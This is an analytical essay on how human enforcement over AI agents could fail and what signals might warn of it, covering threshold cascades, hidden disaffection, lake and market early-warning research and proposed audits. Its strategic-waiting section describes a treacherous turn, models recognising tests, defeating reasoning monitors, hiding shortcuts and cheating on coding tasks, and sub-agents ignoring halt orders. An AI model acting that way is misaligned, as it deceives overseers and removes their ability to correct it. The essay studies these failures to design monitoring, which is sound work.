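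Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its chip-tracking software. The software is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It covers more than 100,000 chips so far, and Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for companies that refuse to install it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Even if each of those chips had the computing power of 2.2 H100s, like the missing chips in the Megaspeed case, together they would make up only about 1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

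An export law would also not cover most of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Even a chip that is where it is supposed to be may be running agents for anyone, since its users can be on another continent.

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November addresses part of this problem. A data centre outside the United States may now need a licence to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips are already on site (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). To comply, operators have to identify their large customers. If they also had to report those customers to the department, some known but unsupervised clusters would be much closer to being monitored.

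## Why enforcement could fail gradually or suddenly

Two marketplaces could each sanction 12% of violations this year and still have very different prospects. People at one may be handing a little more of the enforcement work to AI every month, while at the other a small event may be enough to make most companies stop following the rules. Research on AI, riots and revolutions suggests four ways enforcement over agents could fail. The indicators would look different before each kind of failure, and in two of the four, most indicators could look good until enforcement fails.

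### Gradual displacement

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over their societies without any sudden advance in AI or any openly hostile AI system. Companies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human workers. As AI takes over the work, that need weakens, even if every organisation acts reasonably.

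In the same way, AI could displace the people who enforce rules on agents. Suppose a marketplace uses software to draft decisions on violations, and a person approves each one. The reviewers nearly always agree with the software, so after a year the marketplace lets it decide cases under $500 by itself. Later the software takes over larger cases, and then appeals. Each step saves money and may cause few mistakes, but by the end no person decides whether to penalise a principal.

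If software took over enforcement decisions from people, the sanctioned-violation rate would not show the change. The rate could even rise, because software can process more cases than people can. Tracking human enforcement therefore requires a case log that records whether a person made each decision.

RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, suggests some trends to follow: how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. At the marketplace, they might look like this:

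| | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that reviewers override | 12% | 6% | 2% |
| Median time per decision | 8 minutes | 3 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Cases that software decides alone | 10% | 35% | 70% |

Gradual displacement should produce steady movement in all three, but each trend also has an innocent explanation. For example, reviewers would override fewer recommendations if the software had improved. Auditors could test the reviewers by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones. Overriding 85% of the planted errors in the third year would show that reviewers still use their own judgement, whereas overriding 30% would show that most of their approvals are weak evidence that a recommendation is right.

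These trends would miss what Boudreaux calls agenda control, in which an AI system shapes the options that people see but leaves the decision to them. A reviewer who has to choose between a warning and a $50 fee may never think of suspending the account. To check for this, the marketplace could have a second reviewer decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's list of options, and count how often that reviewer chooses something the list left out.

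#### Replies to the argument

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two accounts of gradual disempowerment, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. That assumption may not hold, because AI development depends on investment, electricity and political support, and mass unemployment or failing institutions could disrupt all three. The loss of influence might then stall or turn into a crisis rather than continue steadily.

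People might also notice what is happening and take their authority back. A marketplace can put its reviewers back in charge at any time, at least at first. Boudreaux gives three reasons why this could become difficult: AI systems might not return control, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and removing AI from many connected processes would be costly.

An organisation can test for lost skills long before any AI system could refuse. One day each quarter, reviewers could decide a sample of cases without AI while auditors record their speed and accuracy. If the reviewers do as well as they did two years earlier, the marketplace could probably still take the work back, even if software decides most cases on other days.

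### Threshold cascades

Enforcement can also collapse because people watch what others do. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains this using riots. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before they do. Joining becomes less risky as the crowd grows, because the police are less likely to arrest any one rioter.

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person joins a riot once a certain number of others have. These thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

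If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, somebody would still break a window, but nobody would join in, because everyone else would need to see at least two people act first. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, so a survey would find almost no difference between this crowd and the one that rioted.

#### Why companies could have thresholds

Companies that operate agents could have thresholds for breaking a rule, because enforcers have limited time. Suppose a marketplace detects every violation but can impose only 20 penalties a month, of $1,000 each. If more than 20 companies each break the spending rule once, they share the risk:

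**expected cost of a violation = 20 × $1,000 ÷ number of violators**

Each new violator lowers the expected cost of breaking the rule for the others. With 50 violators, that cost is $400, and with 200 it is $100. A company that saves $400 by breaking the rule therefore has a threshold of about 50 violators, and one that saves $100 has a threshold of about 200.

#### Why averages give no warning

The crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 is artificial, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve, in which most people's thresholds are close to the average. He calculated the final number of rioters by repeating one step:

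**share acting next = share of people whose threshold is no higher than the share acting now**

He kept the average threshold at 25 and varied only the spread, measured by the standard deviation. The final number of rioters rose gradually to about six and then, at a spread of roughly 12.2, jumped to nearly 100. Solving his equation for a few spreads gives these results:

| Average threshold | Standard deviation | Final number of rioters |
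|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | About 1 |
| 25 | 11 | About 2 |
| 25 | 12 | About 4 |
| 25 | 12.3 | Nearly 100 |

In a marketplace, the equivalent would be a small rise in violations among the companies most willing to break the rule, followed by a collapse in compliance. The rise from one violator to four is large in relative terms, but easy to dismiss while 96 of 100 companies still comply. The average willingness to comply would not have changed, so tracking it would give no warning.

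An enforcer could ask companies how many competitors would have to ignore a rule before they did the same. The answers might show that many thresholds were low, but no survey is precise enough to find the single person whose threshold stopped the riot in Granovetter's example. Chance also means that the same population can stay calm one day and riot the next. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 formed at random from a city where 1% of people had each threshold from 0% to 99%, about half would end with one rioter or none. An indicator based on thresholds could therefore at best estimate the risk of a cascade, and could not predict when one would happen.

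#### Limits of the model

Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that adding a little randomness to individual behaviour in Granovetter's model makes the outcome less sensitive to such tiny differences. In the crowd where only one person acted, the riot would start again if anyone with a threshold of 2 threw a stone on impulse. A lucky gap between thresholds is therefore poor long-term protection. But compliance that has survived many small disturbances probably does not depend on such a gap.

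The simple model also assumes that everyone can see what everyone else is doing. In practice, a company often cannot tell whether its competitors' agents follow the rules, which would slow a cascade. Publishing a high violation rate could therefore start a cascade by showing companies how many others already break the rule. Enforcers should still publish bad figures, but they should have a plan for extra enforcement ready when they do.

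Agents could also have thresholds, meaning the number of others each must see act before it joins in. Copies of the same model might have very similar thresholds, so that either hardly any act or most do. To find out whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face joined in a cascade, an investigator would need to know when each one joined and how many others it had seen join by then.

### Hidden disaffection

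Granovetter took people's thresholds as given. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) asks why nobody notices when a population is close to revolt. He argues that people who dislike their government hide their dislike as long as the opposition seems weak, which he calls preference falsification. Their silence misleads others who feel the same way, so each of them thinks the government has more support than it does.

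Kuran's main example is the Iranian revolution. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. In the spring of 1978, even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the opposition from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would stay in power. In 1991 Kuran applied the same argument to the revolutions that ended communist rule in Eastern Europe in 1989, which surprised almost everyone, including the people who took part.

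Kuran defines a person's private preference as the position that person would take in a secret ballot. He also proposes a measure of "revolutionary potential", which is the size of the shift that a revolution would bring minus the jump in expected opposition needed to start it. Two of his examples show how little public behaviour can reveal:

| | First society | Second society |
|---|---|---|
| Public support for the opposition now | 0% | 0% |
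| Expected support needed to start a revolution | More than 50% | More than 20% |
| Public support after a revolution | 80% | 100% |
| Revolutionary potential | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

Both societies look perfectly stable, but a much smaller shock could bring down the government of the second.

With AI agents, the hidden preferences would mostly belong to the people who run them. Operators might sign their agents' requests and respect spending limits because everyone else seems to, while privately thinking the rules waste money. If one well-known company then dropped the rules openly and kept its customers, many others might follow. Public compliance would stay high until then, even as operators became less willing to comply.

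#### Measuring private willingness

A marketplace will learn little by asking companies whether they intend to keep following its rules, because they know which answer is expected. One way to protect honest answers is to randomize some of the responses. Suppose 1,000 managers each toss a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever they think. Those who get tails say truthfully whether they would stop following the rules if their main competitor did.

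If 650 answer "yes", about 500 of them do so because of the coin. The other 150 come from the 500 or so who answered truthfully, so about 30% of managers would stop. If 800 answer "yes" two years later, the share has risen to about 60%. Orders might still comply 98% of the time in both years. The coin makes the estimate less precise, but the first survey's margin of error, about six percentage points, is small compared with a rise from 30% to 60%.

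Behaviour is better evidence than answers to a hypothetical question. If the marketplace's monitoring fails for a day and companies learn of it, their agents' orders on that day can show how much compliance depends on being watched.

Official compliance figures can mislead, as East Germany's election results did. Elections there traditionally produced 99% approval for the regime, according to Commonweal, but in 1989 young activists verified that the official results were a sham, about six months before that autumn's protests in their town. Some voters had hidden their views, and officials had also falsified the count. A private survey can help with hidden views, but detecting falsified figures requires an independent count, such as a random audit of agents' orders.

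Enforcers may also be at risk when they relax unpopular rules. Kuran attributes the outbreak of the French and Iranian revolutions largely to governments becoming less repressive, which made opposition safer and showed people how widespread it was. A marketplace that drops an unpopular rule should therefore check whether compliance with its other rules falls.

#### Was the disaffection really hidden?

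Kuran's theory is easier to apply after a revolution than before one. In an interview with Persuasion, he also used it to explain the Arab Spring, Donald Trump's election and Brexit. A theory that can explain so many surprises is hard to disprove unless someone measured private preferences beforehand.

The opposition was sometimes visible. Curry's *Before the Fall* describes years of patient work by dissidents and activists from Warsaw to Budapest before the Berlin Wall fell. Observers who paid attention to those groups had some evidence of discontent, even if they could not have predicted the date. For AI agents, similar evidence might be complaints about identity rules, requests for exemptions, and sales of tools for getting around the rules, such as the one BrowserUse already advertises.

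### Strategic waiting

An agent could also hide its intentions. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or shut it down, and stops once it is strong enough to succeed. In Bostrom's story, developers have found that smarter systems are safer. They test a new system in isolation, get the best possible results, and release it.

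A simple calculation shows why its behaviour might change so abruptly. Suppose an agent values successful defection at 10, failed defection at −90 and continued cooperation at 0. If *p* is its chance of success, defection pays only when:

**10 × *p* > 90 × (1 − *p*), or *p* > 90%**

The agent cooperates whether its chance of success is 10% or 89%. Meanwhile, it becomes more capable and makes fewer ordinary mistakes, so its measured violation rate improves. An agent that is strategically waiting should therefore produce the same record as one that is becoming more reliable. If both kinds of agent pass 99% of tests, another pass does not help distinguish them.

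#### Would waiting agents slip early?

The main objection is that faking cooperation is difficult. *Treacherous Turn*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, quotes a 2016 reply in which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because a web of lies soon gets very complicated. If so, a system with bad values would give itself away while it was still weak, which is sometimes called a "sordid stumble". Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) argues more broadly that Bostrom's catastrophe requires a lot to go "consistently and infallibly wrong".

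There is some evidence that concealment makes current models perform worse. *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of Google's safety documents for that model, reports that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive to, but that doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. Less reassuringly, the review also reports that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models did. It quotes Argon rejecting one form of sabotage because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper, a reason that would not apply to an agent that expected nobody to notice.

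The objection is stronger when there are many uncoordinated agents. Suppose 100 agents are waiting, and each has a 1% chance per month of giving itself away. If their slips are independent, the chance that all of them stay hidden for a year is 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or less than one in 100,000.

But a slip exposes an agent only if somebody recognises it. If people recognise only one slip in ten, the chance that all 100 agents stay hidden rises to about 30%. People can misread a warning, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face attack. The slips may also not be independent. If the agents are copies of one model and all avoid the same traps, they could behave almost like a single agent, which would have an 89% chance of getting through the year without a slip.

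If many agents are waiting to resist enforcement, and they are imperfect and differ from one another, early slips are likely to be common. A long period without observed slips would be reassuring only if tests with planted slips showed that people would have recognised real ones.

#### Google's shortcut penalty

A training run at Google shows how a model's reasoning can become less informative without any plan to deceive. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's safety work on the model, and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) contains the figures, which come from a small run that was not part of any production model. In that run, a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without properly doing the task) covered the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions.

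Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more frequent. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise means that the model took 26% more shortcuts, the change for every 100 shortcuts at the start would be:

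| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

The number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. A monitor that counted only words related to shortcuts would have shown a large improvement during the same period.

The penalty was probably the cause. In a comparable run, after Google hid the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout training. Two runs can differ by chance, but the result is what one would expect if training made the penalised words rarer without removing the behaviour.

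The episode is much weaker evidence of strategic waiting. The model kept taking shortcuts throughout training instead of holding back until it could succeed. It still mentioned almost two-thirds of them at the end, so reading its reasoning remained useful. The change also doesn't show that the model meant to hide anything, because training can discourage certain words whether or not a model understands why.

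An agent's shortcuts are not good evidence of a wider plan either. Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on coding tasks that allowed cheating. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Both also cheated on new kinds of task, but neither became egregiously misaligned.

Someone tracking indicators needs to know how a developer uses its monitors. Google avoids training directly against its own, according to the passage Mowshowitz quotes. If another developer does train against its monitors, a fall in flagged violations could mean better behaviour or only less visible violations. Checking the finished work as well as the reasoning can help distinguish the two.

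### When a slow decline leads to a sudden break

The mechanisms can also combine. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens a system's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

Suppose, for example, that the marketplace with 20 penalties a month cuts its enforcement staff and can now impose only ten. The expected cost of a violation halves, so the company that saves $100 by breaking the rule now has a threshold of about 100 violators instead of 200. Other companies' thresholds also fall by about half, even though their attitudes to the rule haven't changed. If few companies are breaking the rule, violations may not rise until a small disturbance starts a cascade. Tracking the number of penalties the marketplace can impose would therefore give an earlier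 warning than tracking the number of violations.

Because the same figures can fit more than one mechanism, it helps to decide in advance what evidence would count against each:

| Mechanism | Expected trace before failure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual displacement | Steady trends in several indicators, such as fewer overrides, faster decisions and wider AI authority | Reviewers still catch planted errors and can do the work without AI |
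| Threshold cascade | Averages barely change, with perhaps a small rise in violations among those most willing to break the rules | Compliance holds after several companies openly break a rule without a penalty |
| Hidden disaffection | Public compliance stays high while private willingness to comply falls | Private surveys match public behaviour, and compliance holds when monitoring lapses |
| Strategic waiting | Indicators are good or improving | Agents behave equally well when they have convincing evidence that nobody is watching and that defection would succeed |

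## Signals that could distinguish gradual decline from an approaching break

Reviewers who read every flag on a marketplace this month may have time to spare, or one busy week could put them permanently behind. The monthly averages could look the same in both cases. Ecologists, climate scientists and economists have similar problems with lakes, ocean currents and stock markets. For about 20 years, some have looked for warnings in how quickly a system recovers from small disturbances, rather than in its average condition.

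### Critical slowing down

A tipping point is a threshold at which a small further change moves a system into a very different state. Shallow lakes are perhaps the best-documented example, according to Dakos's *Expecting the Unexpected* (2011). Underwater plants help keep the water clear, and clear water lets more plants grow. A lake can therefore stay clear as nutrients build up, until the plants can no longer offset them and the water turns murky. Reducing the nutrients slightly does not bring the plants back, because they cannot grow in murky water.

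Near some tipping points, a system takes longer and longer to recover from small shocks, a pattern researchers call critical slowing down. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviewed work suggesting that generic signals could reveal an approaching threshold in systems as different as ecosystems, financial markets and the climate.

A simple equation shows what to look for:

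**x(t+1) = φ × x(t) + noise**

Here *x(t)* is how far some measure is from its normal level in week *t*, such as the number of unread flags above the usual number. The share of that excess that remains a week later is φ (phi), and the noise represents new shocks. The half-life of a shock is ln 0.5 ÷ ln φ, and the variance of *x* is the variance of the noise divided by 1 − φ².

| φ | Half-life of a shock | Variance, as a multiple of the noise variance | Left of 100 extra flags after four weeks |
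|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 weeks | 1.33 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 weeks | 1.96 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 weeks | 5.26 | 66 |

As φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance grows about fourfold but the average does not change. In gradual erosion, the normal level gets worse, so the decline shows up in the average. Before a break of this kind, the average can hold steady while φ rises.

Analysts can estimate φ from ordinary records by calculating lag-1 autocorrelation, which measures how strongly each week's value correlates with the previous week's. Variance is easier to calculate but more ambiguous. If shocks became twice as large, variance would quadruple even if the system recovered as quickly as before.

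### The record in lakes, markets, brains and beehives

The best demonstration in nature of warning signals before a break comes from a lake experiment in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011). The researchers gradually added 42 largemouth bass to a lake dominated by small fish, which had only 39 adult bass. The bass bred and ate the small fish, and by late summer of the third year the food web resembled that of a nearby lake full of bass, which the researchers had left alone for comparison. They sampled both lakes daily for three summers. More than a year before the transition was complete, the amount of algae in the altered lake began to vary much more and to recover from disturbances much more slowly.

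Those signals appeared while the food web was already changing, and the experiment did not test whether anyone could have reversed the change. Carpenter and colleagues describe their conditions as ideal, because they changed the lake slowly, measured it often and had another lake for comparison. The method requires intense, continuous monitoring, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*.

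Stock markets gave mixed results. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, examined three American and two European indices before major crashes. They found no critical slowing down, but variance did rise. They attribute this to shocks growing larger while the markets' ability to recover stayed the same. In 115 years of daily Dow Jones data, they found 16 periods of strongly rising variability. Nine came before a crash or a smaller crisis, and seven were false alarms. The correct warnings began from about three months to five years ahead, so they gave little idea of when to act.

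*No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz, 2019) analysed 2,056 hours of recordings from about 1,650 sites in the brains of 28 patients, who had 105 seizures during that time. About one site in seven passed the statistical test, and most of those showed faster recovery, not slower. Both indicators also followed a daily rhythm, which could hide a real signal or create a false one. Agent activity probably has daily and weekly rhythms too, so analysts should remove them before estimating φ.

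The most recent test, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026), studied ten beehives in Italy. Five had a heavy mite infestation and collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. The table shows how often each indicator would rank a randomly chosen collapsing hive as more at risk than a surviving one. Guessing would score 50%.

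| Indicator | Daily average temperatures | Temperatures every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 32% | 53% |
| Rising autocorrelation | 48% | 38% |
| Falling average temperature | 57% | 66% |

With only ten hives, chance could explain any of these differences. Still, the plain average did better than either of the more sophisticated indicators, which is a good reason to also track ordinary measures such as the number of unread flags.

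#### Looking only at known collapses

Looking back from a famous collapse can make a warning signal seem more reliable than it is. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated animal populations under constant conditions, with no tipping point approaching, and 266 populations died out by chance. Variance and autocorrelation were more likely to rise before those collapses than in the simulations as a whole. A run of chance losses had carried each population steadily downwards, and steady movement in one direction raises both statistics.

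*No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2013) showed that the same pattern appears before any large chance swing, even in a system with only one stable state. Someone who studied only the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in would probably find something that looked like a warning. A fair test would calculate the same signal for every period and many organisations, including those where nothing went wrong. The comparison lake and the surviving hives served this purpose.

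#### Missed collapses and false alarms

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured how often the signals fail. They fitted models to three records and then simulated each system 500 times with a tipping point approaching and 500 times without. The table gives the share of approaching collapses that each method caught when they allowed it a false-alarm rate of 5%:

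| Record | Data points | Rising variance | Fitted model of a tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 16 | 5% | 34% |
| Ice-age climate | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

Rising variance was almost worthless for the water fleas and the ice ages, because an alarm that went off at random 5% of the time would also catch 5% of collapses. The fitted model did much better, but it assumes that the system has a tipping point of a particular mathematical kind. Nobody has established that human enforcement over AI agents has one.

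Combining several indicators may also help. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* reports that a strict alarm threshold for a combined measure gave about 10% false positives and caught up to 65% of collapses. A looser threshold could give up to 16 days' warning, but more than half of its results were false positives.

### How many observations a trend in φ needs

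An estimate of φ from *n* observations has a standard error of about √((1 − φ²) ÷ *n*). The table shows how much data this formula implies an analyst needs in each of two periods for an 80% chance of detecting a change in φ at the usual 5% significance level.

| Change in φ between periods | Observations in each period | Length of both periods, with weekly data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 46 | 1.8 years |
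| 0.5 to 0.7 | 247 | 9.5 years |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 1,090 | 42 years |

These figures assume that φ changes all at once between the periods. If it rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, its average in the second half of the record is only about 0.2 higher than in the first. Detecting that difference would take about 390 observations in total, or seven and a half years of weekly data. Developers replace their models every few months, so a change in φ over that period could easily be due to new software.

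Measuring more often does not help much. If a shock takes a week to fade by half, the backlog hardly changes from one day to the next, so seven daily counts contain little more information about recovery than one weekly count. For the sudden change from 0.5 to 0.9, daily data would shorten the required record only from about 92 weeks to 74. Proverbio and colleagues found a similar limit in a simulated bee colony. With one year of data, no sampling rate, even ten measurements a day, gave a lasting, statistically significant signal. With frequent sampling, signals became detectable after about 1,600 days.

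Measures that recover quickly are therefore best for this purpose. If shocks to a queue of automated checks fade by half in an hour, 390 hourly observations take only 16 days to collect, and a rise in φ over several months would be easy to detect.

### Breaks that give no warning

Critical slowing down should precede some threshold cascades. In Granovetter's model of a riot, φ is how many more people join for each extra person who acts. In his bell-curve example, φ works out at about 0.2 when the spread of thresholds is 10, 0.7 when the spread is 12, and 0.9 or more just before the jump to nearly 100 rioters.

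A single large shock comes with no such warning, because nothing has to weaken beforehand. A marketplace might recover quickly from every small disturbance until someone steals the keys to its identity system and attribution fails overnight. Boettiger and Hastings add that the usual signals may also not appear when a collapse is caused purely by chance or when conditions change too fast for a trend to emerge.

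Recovery from one kind of shock is also weak evidence that a system will recover from another kind. Dakos writes that Caribbean coral reefs seemed to recover from a hurricane in 1981, as they had from many earlier ones. A few years later, disease killed almost all the sea urchins that had kept algae under control, and the corals collapsed as algae took over.

Strategic waiting gives no warning of this kind either, because φ does not measure whether an agent expects defection to succeed.

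Whether an early warning signal appears is only weak evidence of whether a break is approaching. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) found that the most common signals can fail to appear before a collapse even in fairly simple ecological models. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identified classes of systems that always show the signals although they have no critical transitions.

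### Forecasting political instability

Political scientists have had some success with a different approach, which looks for conditions that make a country vulnerable instead of signs that a break is near. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, compared 117 outbreaks of civil war, democratic collapse and similar crises with stable countries in the same regions and years. Their model, which the CIA funded, uses only four variables:

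- **Type of government.** Countries with partly democratic institutions and bitterly divided factions had more than 30 times the odds of instability that full autocracies had.
- **Infant mortality**, relative to the world average.
- **Armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries.**
- **Government discrimination** against a minority.

Two years ahead, the model correctly classified just over 80% of both the outbreaks and the stable cases. More complicated models, including neural networks, were not substantially better. Goldstone and colleagues then tested the model on 1995 to 2004, using only earlier data to make each year's forecast. They flagged the fifth of countries with the highest estimated risk:

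| | Instability began two years later | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 233 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 992 |

Each count is one country in one year. The model flagged 18 of the 21 outbreaks, but 93% of its flags were false alarms because outbreaks are rare. Even so, instability was about 24 times as likely after a flag as without one. The flags are therefore useful for deciding which countries to watch closely, but they are wrong too often to justify a step like evacuating an embassy.

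Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found in *The Future is a Moving Target* that the model's accuracy peaked in the same ten years that the original researchers had used to test it, and was relatively poor afterwards. They conclude that the causes of instability change over time. A similar model for AI agents would be even harder to build and keep accurate, because agents change faster than governments and there is no list of 117 past breaks to learn from.

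### Five candidate signals for AI agents

Nobody appears to have tested whether any of the following signals predicts a break in enforcement over AI agents. The reasons for using them come from the research above and from how enforcement works.

| Signal | Data needed | Under gradual decline | Before a break | Most likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery time after an incident | Size and date of each shock, and a frequent count such as unread flags | The normal level worsens, and recovery lengthens slowly | Recovery lengthens sharply while the normal level looks fine | Incidents have become larger or more complicated |
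| Clustering of violations | Time of each violation and the model behind each agent | More violations, spread over many weeks and models | A similar average, but in larger bursts among agents with the same model | A new detector finds many old violations at once |
| Observation gap | Results of the same tasks with and without signs of monitoring | Violation rates rise equally in both | The rate rises only when agents appear to be unobserved | Agents treat a sign of monitoring as a reminder of the rule |
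| Concentration | Share of agent actions that depend on each provider | Little change | One provider's share is high or rising | Customers are moving to a provider with better controls |
| Halt-drill failures | Result of each halt order, for jobs chosen at random | Most jobs take longer to stop | Most jobs stop as quickly as before, but a few do not stop | Auditors chose harder jobs than last time |

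#### Recovery time after an incident

Suppose a marketplace's reviewers can read 2,500 flags a week, and a faulty software update produces 1,000 extra flags. The time they need to catch up depends on how busy they already were:

| Ordinary flags per week | Spare capacity per week | Time to clear the extra 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1,000 | 1 week |
| 2,000 | 500 | 2 weeks |
| 2,400 | 100 | 10 weeks |
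| 2,500 | 0 | Never |

In an ordinary week, reviewers read every flag in all four cases, so the share of flags read would give no warning. This backlog shrinks by a fixed number each week instead of a fixed share, so it does not follow the equation for φ exactly, but its recovery also slows as the limit approaches. The marketplace could also track spare capacity directly, without waiting for an incident.

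Wilkat and colleagues note that the ideal way to detect critical slowing down is to disturb a system slightly and watch it recover. This is often not feasible, but enforcers can do it fairly easily. Auditors could add a burst of harmless planted flags and time how long reviewers take to clear them. If the results of repeated drills normally vary by about 40%, seven drills in each of two years would probably reveal a doubling of recovery time. Detecting a trend in φ would take hundreds of observations. The bursts should be small, and auditors should be ready to withdraw them if a real incident occurs.

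#### Clustering across agents that share a model

If 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of breaking a rule in any week, they commit 10 violations a week on average. If their mistakes are independent, nearly every week has between 4 and 17 violations. But if the agents share a model with a hidden flaw, they could commit none for 49 weeks and then 500 in the next, which gives the same average.

The variance of the weekly counts divided by their average is about 1 for the independent agents and about 490 for those with the shared flaw. If bursts are small and frequent, two years of weekly counts could reveal a doubling of this ratio from one year to the next. Rare bursts are much harder to detect. Half a year of data has about a 60% chance of containing none of the 500-violation bursts, so it is also useful to run tests that give many copies of a model the same temptation.

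Agents involved in a burst may have influenced one another, or they may have reacted separately to the same web page or software update. Investigators can often tell which by checking whether the later agents had any contact with the earlier ones.

#### The observation gap

A tester can give agents the same tasks with and without signs that someone is watching, and compare how often they break the rules. The results might change in two quite different ways:

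| | Violations when apparently observed | Violations when apparently unobserved |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 2% | 3% |
| Second year, gradual decline | 4% | 5% |
| Second year, growing gap | 1% | 6% |

Someone who saw only the observed results would think the agents in the last row had improved. Distinguishing 1% from 6% takes about 200 runs in each condition, while distinguishing 2% from 3% takes about 3,800.

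A gap in behaviour between the two versions is much more informative than the absence of one. An agent that recognises both versions as tests may behave equally well in both. An agent that is waiting until it expects defection to succeed might also behave well when it believes nobody is watching.

A notice that an auditor will read the session may also make an agent more careful by reminding it of the rules. Testers can check for this by adding a third version that repeats the rule but doesn't mention monitoring. If violations fall just as much in that version, the gap is probably not a sign of deception.

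#### Concentration of dependence on one provider

Like the variables in Goldstone and colleagues' model, concentration shows how much damage a failure could do but not when one will occur. Suppose that enforcers sanction 12% of violations and that attribution depends on several identity services. The sanction rate falls to 9% if a service that supports a quarter of attributions fails, and to 3.6% if the failed service supports 70% of them.

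Counting providers can hide a shared weakness. Ten identity services that run on the same cloud platform can fail together, so the data should include the suppliers that each provider depends on.

Concentration also has advantages. A single large provider may keep better records than twenty small ones, and a regulator can reach it with one order. The provider's share is therefore easier to interpret alongside the results of an outage drill. If investigators can still attribute most actions during a one-day drill, a high share is much less worrying.

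#### Failures in halt drills

A longer median halt time suggests gradual decline, perhaps because jobs now use more outside services. A stable median with a growing number of jobs that do not stop at all is a more worrying sign of an approaching break. Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% in the share of jobs that fail to stop would take about 760 jobs in each period, and detecting a rise from 1% to 10% would take about 100.

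Enforcers should investigate single failures without waiting for a trend. If one job keeps running because its sub-agents ignored an order to stop, the cause may be a flaw that affects every job with the same design. Auditors should also repeat some standard jobs in every drill and report those results separately, so that a change in the mix of jobs doesn't cause a false alarm.

### Which signals have data today

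Concentration is the only signal with a published series covering several years, and that series covers only computing power. It consists of Epoch AI's estimates of the share that five large companies own. No comparable figures appear to exist for the identity services or models that agents depend on.

Developers could measure the observation gap now, because it requires only test runs. They could also publish the results of halt drills, but so far OpenAI has reported only a single maximum stopping time. Recovery times are probably available in many organisations' records of flags and incidents. Clustering is harder to measure, because someone would have to match marketplaces' records of violations with model vendors' logs.

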